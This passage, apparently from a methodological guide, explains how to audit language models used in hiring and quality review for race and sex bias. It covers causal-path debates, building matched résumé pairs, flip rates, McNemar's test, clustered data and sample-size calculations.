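Yu and colleagues found six results in which direct and indirect effects cancelled out in this way. They did not count results in which the two indirect effects cancelled each other out, as in the accountants' row. Their full results contain seven more such cases, with a total near zero and significant effects of opposite sign through proxies and qualifications. Both indirect routes had significant effects in 53 of the 120 results. Only six results showed an effect through qualifications alone, and another six through proxies alone. Most of the effects are less than three points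 out of 100, so they would change a decision only for applicants close to the pass mark.

The direct effects should be interpreted more cautiously. They were significant in 49 of the 80 results without photos, although those résumés never state the applicant's race or sex. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute from names and other details. But when a model infers sex from a name, the effect passes through the name, so it belongs to the proxy route.

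The estimation method probably explains at least part of the puzzle. To get stable estimates, Yu and colleagues grouped first names into broad categories such as male-typical, female-typical and neutral, states into four regions, and seven levels of education into three. If a model scores a bachelor's degree above an associate's degree, the grouped data cannot show it, and the estimate may count the resulting difference between men and women as part of the direct effect. The separate figures for software developers, −0.88 and −0.78, are therefore less reliable than their sum, and even the sum may include some effect of education.

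Photos remove this ambiguity about the source because they show the applicant's apparent sex. InternVL2-8B's direct effect for construction labourers was 0.14 points without photos and 7.36 with them. The direct effect grew noticeably in eight of 20 such comparisons.

Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a known bias deliberately added to a model. Their race results may also understate the effect of race through names, because only surnames carry racial information in PopResume, whereas first names carried it in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The split between the name and qualifications effects depends on the applicants as well as the model, because the qualifications effect varies with how far the groups' education and experience differ. PopResume takes those differences from people who already hold the jobs, so an employer with a different pool of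 applicants could get a different split from the same model.

### Who decides which routes are legitimate

Yu and colleagues chose to count effects through education and experience as fair, and they describe this as one plausible choice among several. In a US disparate-impact case, a court decides whether the employer has shown business necessity. *Mind the Gap* (2024) translates disparate treatment and disparate impact into causal terms: disparate treatment forbids a direct effect, while disparate impact may cover direct, indirect and spurious differences unless business necessity justifies them. An auditor can use this translation to work out what to measure once someone has decided what is necessary for the job.

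For the construction labourers, the result depends heavily on that judgement. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's small advantage for white applicants came through education and experience, so Yu and colleagues class it as a disparity driven by legitimate qualifications. Yet in *Griggs*, the employer lost because a high school diploma had no significant relation to performance in the jobs at issue. A court that took the same view of labouring jobs would treat education as a forbidden route. Experience could be challenged in a similar way where earlier employers turned members of a group away. An address, by contrast, may be relevant to a job that requires people to arrive at short notice. More routes would count as permitted under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, which presumes that tests are job related, than under the older reading.

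A model can look fairer under a stricter standard. If every effect of sex counts as unfair, the average effect on the software developers' scores is about zero, and GPT-4o-mini seems even-handed. If effects through education and experience are allowed, the remaining effects favour women by 1.66 points, and men could reasonably object.

The choice also determines which group criterion a model comes closest to meeting. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) reports an experiment that removed the forbidden effects from a dataset under four lists of permitted variables. With no variables permitted, the results came closest to demographic parity and furthest from predictive parity. Permitting more variables moved them towards predictive parity. The COMPAS dispute can thus be seen as a disagreement about which causes of a difference a court may take as given.

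An auditor can avoid deciding alone which effects are unfair by reporting the attribute's effect along each causal path separately, naming the variables on that path, and stating who classified them.

### Whether race or sex can change on its own

All these calculations assume that an attribute can change while the rest of a person stays fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. The sketch seems to isolate the effect of race by changing nothing else about Murphy.

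Kohler-Hausmann starts from the constructivist view that institutions such as slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories and gave them their meaning. On this view, race shapes a person's schooling, work and neighbourhood, and also how other people interpret those facts. If a researcher removes all of this to isolate "race alone", only a bodily feature with no more social significance than freckles is left, but if the researcher keeps it, the two people compared differ in far more than one variable. Kohler-Hausmann compares isolating race to asking how a country would fare as Germany instead of Uruguay with its history, language and institutions unchanged.

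Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can work around the practical limits on intervening on race, but argues that even the imagined experiment is incoherent.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument against causal diagrams. A diagram assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without changing the others. They contrast causes with constituents. A rock causes a window to break, but papal infallibility is part of what Catholicism is rather than an effect of it. Without the Pope, the Mass and the resurrection, Catholicism would have little left whose effect a researcher could measure.

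They see sex at Berkeley similarly, with the association of mathematics with men being part of what sex means socially. In a society where men and women chose the same subjects, being a woman would mean something different, and an admissions committee might react to it differently. If so, an auditor cannot separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through choice of department. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes that path-specific methods include more of the effects of race than a direct-effect test does, but still begin by switching race at the top of a causal diagram.

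Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers first describe what makes up a social category, and then argue about what fairness requires given that description. This could improve the choice of which causal paths to permit, but it doesn't give an auditor a number for comparing two models.

### Changing only what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, reply by leaving the applicant unchanged and asking how a decision-maker would respond if they perceived the applicant's race or sex differently, for example because of a changed name. Their approach starts at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the attribute, so everything that happened earlier, including the applicant's education, counts as background that the experimenter may hold constant.

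The reply works only if there is an identifiable decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, accepts a jury or a particular firm as one but rejects "the public" or all US employers, because nobody can say when such a group first perceives a person's race. A specific version of a hiring model easily meets this condition, since an auditor knows exactly what input it received.

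In the 2007 post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner says that this approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from whatever happened before the first perception. US law often excuses an employer from discrimination that occurred before an applicant applied. But it may not excuse a university that spends less on women's sport because its female students show less interest, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest.

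For software developers in PopResume, men gained 1.63 points through the qualifications route. A name swap would miss this gain because it holds education and experience fixed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, doubt that even the perception of race can be isolated. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches, who shows people a woman moving a stick and speaking. Observers see a witch casting a spell if she wears a pointed hat, but a woman talking to herself if she wears a flat one, so the hat changes how they understand the rest of the scene. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite experiments in which distinctively Black names prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher who adjusts for class has therefore removed part of what people perceive when they perceive race. Doing so may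 be right, but justifying it requires a view about which applicants deserve equal treatment.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements, some of which a researcher can vary separately. Kohler-Hausmann replies that each element's effect may come from its place in the whole bundle. Auditors can accept this and still run the test, as long as they report which cue they changed. "Changing the name from Emily to Lakisha lowered the score by two points" is a clear finding even if nobody can say how much of the drop reflects race and how much reflects assumed class.

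Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still say that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, and Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies important and valuable. Kohler-Hausmann argues that these studies persuade us because we already believe that people with the same credentials should get the same response, whatever their race.

The objection also has less force against software than against studies of society. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson propose interpreting a racial gap in health as the gap that would remain if Black and white people had the same distribution of social and economic circumstances. Kohler-Hausmann asks why race would still have the same relation to health in a society that had changed so much. But a hiring model's scoring rule stays the same when the applicants change, at least until somebody updates the model. An auditor can submit any combination of name, address and experience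 and observe the score, so modularity holds for the arrows from the résumé to the score.

It remains disputed whether a causal graph should include arrows from race or sex to the résumé. An auditor who doubts those arrows can still use PopResume's qualifications figure as a descriptive estimate of how much of the difference in average scores is associated with the groups' different education and experience. This use doesn't require any claim about what an applicant would have been like with a different race or sex.

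## Building matched test inputs

An auditor who changes the name on a résumé has to make sure nothing else changes. To build matched inputs, the auditor chooses source documents and cues to the protected attribute, writes the versions, and checks them for other differences. A mistake at any step can look like bias in the results or hide real bias.

### Source documents

The documents should resemble what the model will receive in use. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,484 public résumés in 24 occupational categories. The résumés carried no names, and all but one had "Company Name" in place of employers' names. This kept employers' reputations from affecting the results, but real applications do name employers.

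Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had a language model write a résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They asked for small weaknesses in the résumés, such as slightly too little experience, because a perfect applicant would score near 100 and no cue could raise the score further. They also left out advertisements that required a particular language or ethnicity.

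Some audits ask a model to choose between two different CVs, one from a man and one from a woman. The model may then choose a CV because it is better, not because of the candidate's gender. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* describes a design that removes this problem by showing the model every pair twice, with the genders swapped the second time. If the model chooses the same CV both times, the content explains the choice. Content can't explain choosing the man both times, because his CV is different each time.

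### What each cue signals

No cue signals only the protected attribute.

| Cue | What else it may signal | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attribute | That the applicant chose to disclose it, or that the input is a fairness test | Test indirect cues as well |
| Name | Class, education, income, citizenship, age | Use many names and check how readers perceive them |
| Pronouns | Age or politics, because only some applicants list them | Put them in both versions or in neither |
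| Honorific | Marital status, in the case of "Mrs." | Use "Ms.", or compare the two |
| Affiliation or hobby | Skills, contacts, wealth | Match the activities in kind and level |
| Dialect | Education, region, fluency | Keep the content the same |
| Descriptive wording | Ability, seniority | Vary it separately from the name |

These side signals can change the result. When Keita and colleagues had GPT-3.5 estimate salaries in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the gap in favour of men was $570 wider for "Mrs." than for "Ms."

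Dialect is especially hard to isolate. Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Filters* that language models scored anonymised Indian interview transcripts lower than British ones, and linked the difference to features such as sentence complexity and vocabulary range. Changing the names within the Indian transcripts had no significant effect, so an audit that swapped only names would have missed the disparity. But the Indian and British transcripts came from different interviews, so the answers may also have differed in quality. A matched test would need the same answers written in both dialects.

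### Names and how models read them

A handful of names per group is too few, because a model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to race or sex. Suppose each first name shifts a salary estimate by its own amount, with a standard deviation of $1,000. With k names in each group, these shifts alone give the comparison between two groups a standard error of

$1,000 × √(2/k)

This is $707 with four names and $141 with 100. Adding more résumés doesn't reduce it.

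Keita and colleagues used 670 to 1,452 full names for each combination of sex and racial or ethnic group, but they built these from only 30 to 50 first names. If models respond mainly to first names, the pool is less varied than the number of full names suggests, and the formula gives a standard error of $200 to $258.

The auditor should also check whether readers recognise the group a name is supposed to signal. Keita and colleagues showed 504 of their résumés to four of the models they tested and asked them to identify each applicant's race or ethnicity, with "cannot tell" as an option. The table gives the share of answers that named the intended group.

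| Intended group | Full résumé | Honorific and name only |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100% | 94% |
| Asian | 99% | 81% |
| Black | 99% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 100% | 84% |
| Native American | 48% | 42% |
| White | 8% | 30% |

The weak result for Black names was probably caused by the name lists, since between a third and a half of the Black versions had a surname, such as Johnson, that was also in the list of white surnames. The full résumés did better because they also mentioned Black professional organisations. The white versions mentioned a university alumni network and volunteer mentoring, which applicants of any race could list.

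In the study, Asian versions had the highest estimated salaries on average, and white and Native American versions had the lowest. In the check, the models also failed most often to identify these two lowest-ranked groups. As Keita and colleagues point out, the ranking may therefore partly reflect how clearly a résumé signals any minority group. But a model that answers "cannot tell" may still respond to a name, so a failed check does not show that the cue had no effect.

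### Separating the name from the wording

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of the 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same. In one pair, a sales assistant's résumé described "Mrs. Nancy Wright (she/her)" as a "sympathetic" professional and "project director", and "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)" as a "strong" professional and "business leader". In the closing sentence, Wright's colleagues called her caring and supportive, while Hill's called him strategic and driven.

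Five models processed every version in two roles: an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and a senior human resources expert with fairness training. For each version, they estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The job lists differed less, with a managerial job listed first 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men. The recommendations described women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones.

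The salary gap could come from the applicant's apparent sex or from the wording, since "business leader" may suggest a more senior person than "project director". To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés, in their white and Black versions, and added two crossed versions. One had the male name, honorific and pronouns (the "identity header") above the female-coded wording, and the other had the female header above the male-coded wording.

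Write S(h, w) for the average salary estimate with header h and wording w, each male (m) or female (f). Then:

Header effect = ½ [S(m, f) − S(f, f)] + ½ [S(m, m) − S(f, m)]

Wording effect = ½ [S(f, m) − S(f, f)] + ½ [S(m, m) − S(m, f)]

The crossed terms cancel when the effects are added, leaving the original gap, S(m, m) − S(f, f). The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions.

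| Role and model | Header | Wording | Total gap | Header's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 | – |
| Recruiter, DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 | 59% |
| Recruiter, Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 | 36% |
| Recruiter, Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 | 32% |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o-mini | −0.19 (not significant) | +1.49 | +1.29 | – |
| Senior expert, DeepSeek | +0.45 (not significant) | +1.51 | +1.96 | – |
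| Senior expert, Llama | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 | 54% |
| Senior expert, Mistral | +0.47 (not significant) | +2.85 | +3.32 | – |

The wording raised the estimate in every row, while the header had a detectable effect in only four. In those four, the header accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap and the wording for the rest. These shares are approximate because there were only 300 résumés.

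The experiment gives no evidence that GPT-4o-mini assigns men higher pay for the same résumé, though an auditor who saw only the original gap might conclude that it does. Assigning higher pay to a "business leader" may be a reasonable response to the text. It can still disadvantage women if people tend to describe them in the other vocabulary, because the wording then acts as a proxy for gender.

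The two effects can also interact. When Mistral acted as the recruiter, the male header added $457 when the résumé used female-coded wording and $1,365 when it used male-coded wording. A name swap would therefore produce different results depending on the wording of the source résumés.

Two simpler checks could not have separated the effects. Differences among the phrases used for each sex explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the gap, but this does not measure the difference between the male and female sets. Telling the models to judge "based on the name only" widened the gap in eight of ten cases, but the models still received the whole résumé, and an auditor can remove a cue only by deleting it from the input.

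All five models are old, so the study's method is more useful to an auditor today than its salary figures. GPT-3.5 is retired, so the crossed experiment does not include it. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024.

### Cues that survive anonymisation

Many employers remove names before screening. Tan and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using 18 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 100 nameless résumés and added a section to each listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of this section for each combination of two genders and four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), which made 4,000 résumés.

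Tan and colleagues found that models could easily identify the applicants' intended ethnicity and gender. The models' F1 scores, where 1 means every identification is right, were at least 0.93 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. The researchers then removed cues one category at a time. Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score fell from 0.97 to 0.13 once languages were removed. Gender depended on several weak cues together. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. In a separate check, 32 volunteers judged 89% of the résumés realistic and identified the intended groups almost perfectly.

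Each model then compared every version with the original résumé, which had no such section. In Tan and colleagues' view, a fair model would choose each version half the time. In gender-balanced occupations, the models on average chose the Chinese versions 65% of the time, the Caucasian 61%, the Malay 59% and the Indian 58%.

All four rates are above 50%, probably because a résumé with hobbies and languages looks more complete than one without them. The distance from 50% therefore partly measures the effect of listing any hobbies and languages, so the differences between the groups are better evidence of unequal treatment.

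Even those differences have several possible explanations. The Caucasian sections included sailing and dressage, while one for Malay women included caring for younger siblings, so they differed in apparent wealth as well as ethnicity. Listing a robotics club may also suggest a useful skill. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test on four models, changing only the line that listed languages. The Chinese version still did best in all four, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini.

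This test rules out hobbies and activities as the explanation, but speaking Mandarin is a skill. A recruiter might value it for dealing with customers even when the advertisement doesn't ask for it, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnically Chinese. The results show that removing names leaves strong proxies in place, but not how much of the models' response to those proxies is unjustified.

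### Generating pairs automatically

Writing pairs by hand limits how many situations an auditor can cover. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, developed a framework called CAFFE that generates them with a language model. It borrows its format from software testing, so each test records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the score needed to pass. The procedure has five steps:

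1. **Collect stereotypes.** GPT-4o-mini reduced 1,508 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of social stereotypes, to a topic and two groups, such as "emotional sensitivity, gay men, straight men". Two of the researchers checked every entry and corrected those that misstated the original.
2. **Write the pairs.** For each entry, GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned. It did this for four purposes: asking a question, seeking a recommendation, giving an instruction and requesting clarification.
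3. **Decide when to stop.** The researchers added prompts one at a time until three in a row had contributed almost no new vocabulary. Half of the entries needed twelve or fewer, so they settled on twelve, which gives 72,384 pairs.
4. **Run the prompts.** The tester sends both versions to the model under test and collects the answers.
5. **Compare the answers.** A pair fails if the similarity of its two answers is below a chosen threshold, which was 0.9 in the main experiments.

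On a sample of 10,858 pairs, GPT-4o-mini failed 75% of the tests, Mistral 7B 88% and Llama 2 93%. These rates depend heavily on the similarity measure. They were calculated with latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together. With a measure based on a neural network's representation of the text, GPT-4o-mini failed at most 6%. Parziale and colleagues chose the measure that flagged the most pairs, but nobody had labelled which differences were unfair, so a higher count is not evidence of greater accuracy.

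Many of the pairs also contain different questions. In one pair, the first prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the second is about how it affects straight men. Well-informed answers would differ because the two groups face different expectations. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that some differences are appropriate and leave the judgement to the tester. Twelve varied phrasings do not fix an invalid comparison, so the tester should first decide whether both prompts deserve the same answer.

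### Finding construction errors in the results

Keita and colleagues used a program to reject any difference between versions outside the inserted cues, but such a program can't check whether the inserted text is plausible. Their template began every summary with "A", which produced openings such as "A understanding, seasoned professional". Four of the ten male adjectives start with a vowel, but only two of the ten female ones do. If the template used all the adjectives equally often, 40% of male versions and 20% of female versions began with a grammatical error. A model that penalises bad grammar would then lower men's estimates more often, and the measured gap would be too small.

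A leaked cue is an unintended sign of the attribute being tested. If the source résumé says "waitress", both versions suggest a woman, which can pull the measured difference towards zero. Auditors can prevent this by searching for gendered and ethnic terms before writing the versions. Keita and colleagues removed the words "exotic" and "primitive" from six résumés because a reader might take them as ethnic descriptions.

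Inserted words can also reappear in the answers. The models' recommendations often repeated the adjectives in the résumé, so the test itself caused part of the difference in tone. In the recruiter role, the share of warm adjectives was 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points higher for women than for men. After Keita and colleagues removed the inserted words, the difference was between zero and 1.3 points.

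They removed the same words from both recommendations in a pair. Removing "strong" only from the men's recommendations, because only the men's résumés contained it, would have created a new difference. To confirm that their method created no difference of its own, they replaced each woman's recommendation with a copy of the man's and measured a difference of exactly zero.

A model may also react to any edit. Seshadri (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models that retrieve résumés for a job can be as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. An auditor can test for this with control pairs, for example by replacing a name with another from the same group or by submitting the same résumé twice.

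Keita and colleagues did the latter with GPT-4o-mini on eight résumés. They took the top five job titles from each answer and measured overlap as the number of titles on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap between the male and female versions was 0.53, close to the 0.52 between two answers to exactly the same prompt. The differences between the male and female lists could therefore be ordinary variation between answers.

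## Running the test and computing the result

The auditor submits both inputs in each matched pair to the model and counts the decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026, following the design of Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment. It used about 6,000 entry-level US job postings with four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model received one profile at a time, acted as a hiring manager, and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

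### Three results from two counts

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the 14 models, gave both profiles the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it called back only the White-coded name, and in 443 only the Black-coded one. These 1,396 are the discordant pairs, meaning pairs whose two versions receive different decisions. An auditor can compute three results from them:

Net gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

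Flip rate = (953 + 443) / 24,024 = 5.8%

McNemar's statistic = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

The net gap is the difference between the two groups' callback rates. Pairs with matching answers add equally to both rates, so only discordant pairs, where the answers differ, affect the gap. The flip rate is the share of all pairs that are discordant, regardless of which group gets the callback.

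McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the net gap. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either side. We would then expect 698 of the 1,396 pairs to favour White-coded names, with a standard deviation of about 19. The observed count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. The statistic is roughly the square of this distance in standard deviations, and subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. If the name made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

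GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of all profiles, so the callback rates were about 92% for White-coded names and 90% for Black-coded names. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. But because the model rejected so few profiles overall, this small gap means it rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often than White-coded ones.

### Newer models and the reversed gap

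The table gives the same results for six of the models. A positive gap favours White-coded names.

| Model | Only White-coded name called back | Only Black-coded name called back | Flip rate | Net gap (points) | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 | 143 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (2025) | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% | −0.37 | 4.1 |
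| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 | 0.6 |

Of the 13 models released from 2024 on, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four had no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on either attribute.

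Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers align models after the initial training on text. Their experiment measures only the models' decisions, so it can't confirm that cause, and it includes only one model from 2023. The prompts were also short, and a fuller prompt can change a model's gap.

An auditor needs both the net gap and the flip rate because they can rank models in opposite order. GPT-oss-120b has a net gap close to zero, but its decision differed between names in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as for GPT-3.5-turbo. It therefore looks like the fairer of the two models by net gap and the less fair by flip rate. Gemma-4-31B has the lowest flip rate, but nearly two thirds of its discordant pairs favour the same group, which is strong evidence of a small preference.

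A high flip rate with no net gap has several possible explanations. The model may favour one group for some jobs and the other group for different jobs, as the employers in the field experiment did with men and women. An auditor can check this by computing the net gap for each occupation. The model may instead react to particular names for reasons unrelated to race, or its answers may vary at random.

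### Separating the cue from random variation

The auditor measures random variation by submitting the same input several times. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that made a series of clinical decisions about 16 invented patients, running each case ten times and comparing every pair of runs. The decision differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

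An auditor who changed the patient's race in such a system and found a flip rate of 8.7% would have no evidence that race mattered. But a flip rate near the rerun rate doesn't show that race has no effect either. For a yes-or-no decision with one run of each version, Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this relation:

Expected flip rate = average rerun rate of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

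Suppose a model calls back an applicant 80% of the time under one name and 70% under the other. Two runs on the first version of the application give different decisions 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and two runs on the second do so 42% of the time, for an average of 37%. One run on each version gives different decisions 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of the time. The ten-point disadvantage raises the flip rate by only one point, while the net gap would be the full ten points.

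The net gap can still miss effects that cancel out. If half of the applicants have a 70% chance under the first name and 30% under the second, and the other half have the reverse, the net gap is zero. But the flip rate is 58%, 16 points above the rerun rate of 42%, which shows that the name affects the decisions. To find this excess, the auditor has to run both versions repeatedly, at least on a sample of the pairs.

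Gao and colleagues scored each profile once. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. That may not hold for every model. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines never gave contradictory answers, but a model they accessed through a provider's servers did. Gao's team also used providers' servers, so some of GPT-oss-120b's 2,803 flips may be noise. The model's callback rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and Gao's team doesn't explain the difference. This is another reason to repeat the model's runs before drawing conclusions.

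Random variation also depends on the settings. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the variation for the main clinical model. An auditor should therefore use the same settings as the employer or hospital, and take a majority vote over several runs only if the deployed system does.

A model may change its answer when somebody rewords the input, even if it has no gender bias. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When the researchers reworded a sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same kind of comparison found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the control doesn't make every effect disappear.

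### Flip rates and score differences in a contact centre

Many models give a score as well as a decision. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) audited 18 models that review customer service calls. These reviews can affect an employee's pay and promotion. The models read a transcript and answered questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer. They also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 and wrote coaching notes, which were scored separately.

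The researchers used 3,000 real transcripts and changed one detail at a time, such as the agent's name, the agent's past performance or the politeness of the wording. They reported the flip rate for yes-or-no answers. For scores, they reported the mean absolute score difference, the average size of the change between two versions, ignoring its direction.

They also sent each original transcript to the models several times to measure how much the answers varied on their own.

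| Model | Flip rate across all changes | Variation between identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same flip rate, but random variation could explain most of DeepSeek-R1's flips and none of Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models respond systematically to the changes, which is well supported for the changes taken together but less so for protected attributes. The overall flip rates cover 13 kinds of change, most of them unrelated to any protected attribute. Adding notes from earlier coaching had the largest effect, flipping 16.4% of answers on average. Changing the agent's gender flipped 6.8%, about the same as changing how polite (6.9%) or formal (7.1%) the agent's language was, so the gender effect could be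 the models' ordinary sensitivity to edits. For ethnicity, changing names and cultural expressions together flipped 9.7% of answers, compared with 6.0% for names alone, but it also changed more of the text.

Changing the agent's gender moved the confidence score by an average of 4.1 points, regardless of direction. This average would be the same whether every woman lost 4.1 points or half lost 4.1 and half gained 4.1. Random variation also increases it, because noise in either direction counts as a positive difference. An auditor should also report the average signed difference, such as women's scores minus men's, to show whether one group tends to lose.

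### Clustered data

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent of one another. Pairs built from the same résumé or job posting usually aren't, since a model that reacts to a name in one of them is more likely to do so in the others. The usual adjustment for groups of m pairs is

Effective number of pairs = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between pairs in the same group. An auditor who puts 40 pairs of names on each of 100 résumés has 4,000 pairs. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 800 independent ones, and the true standard error is more than twice what the simple formula gives. Such mistakes are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

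Gao and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their original 6,006, allowing repeats, and computed the net gap from all the pairs attached to them. They did this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, practically the same as the one from the formula for independent pairs, so pairs from the same posting had little in common beyond the overall effect.

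Resampling only the postings keeps the names fixed, so an auditor who wants to generalise to other Black and White names should resample the names as well.

### Many comparisons

When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Across 14 models with no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51% if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. The results for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041) are not significant at this threshold, which leaves seven models that significantly favour Black-coded names.

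*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method relaxes the threshold step by step from the smallest p-value to the largest, while limiting the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Of the 14 race results, those for Grok and Gemini are no longer significant under Holm's method, but Grok's remains significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. A regulator about to accuse a company would want Holm's stricter standard, while a developer deciding which models to examine further could use Benjamini-Hochberg. Either correction should cover every test the auditor ran, including those left out of the report.

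### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on the flip rate. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, it is approximately

Pairs needed = 7.85 × flip rate / (net gap)²

With a flip rate of 8% and a gap of one percentage point, this gives 7.85 × 0.08 / 0.01² = 6,280, or about 6,300 pairs. Detecting a half-point gap takes four times as many, about 25,000. A higher flip rate requires more pairs because discordant pairs that favour either side at random make a consistent difference harder to detect. At 12%, a one-point gap takes about 9,400 pairs.

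An auditor needs far fewer applicants with matched pairs than with separate groups. With two groups of unrelated applicants and callback rates near 50%, detecting a one-percentage-point gap would take about 39,000 applicants per group.

The formula also gives the size of gap an existing audit could have detected. With 24,024 pairs and a flip rate of 8%, Gao and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a point. For an audit with 300 pairs to have the same chance, the gap would have to be at least 4.6 points, more than twice the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures assume independent pairs, so an auditor with clustered data needs more pairs.

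### Why a non-significant gap does not prove fairness

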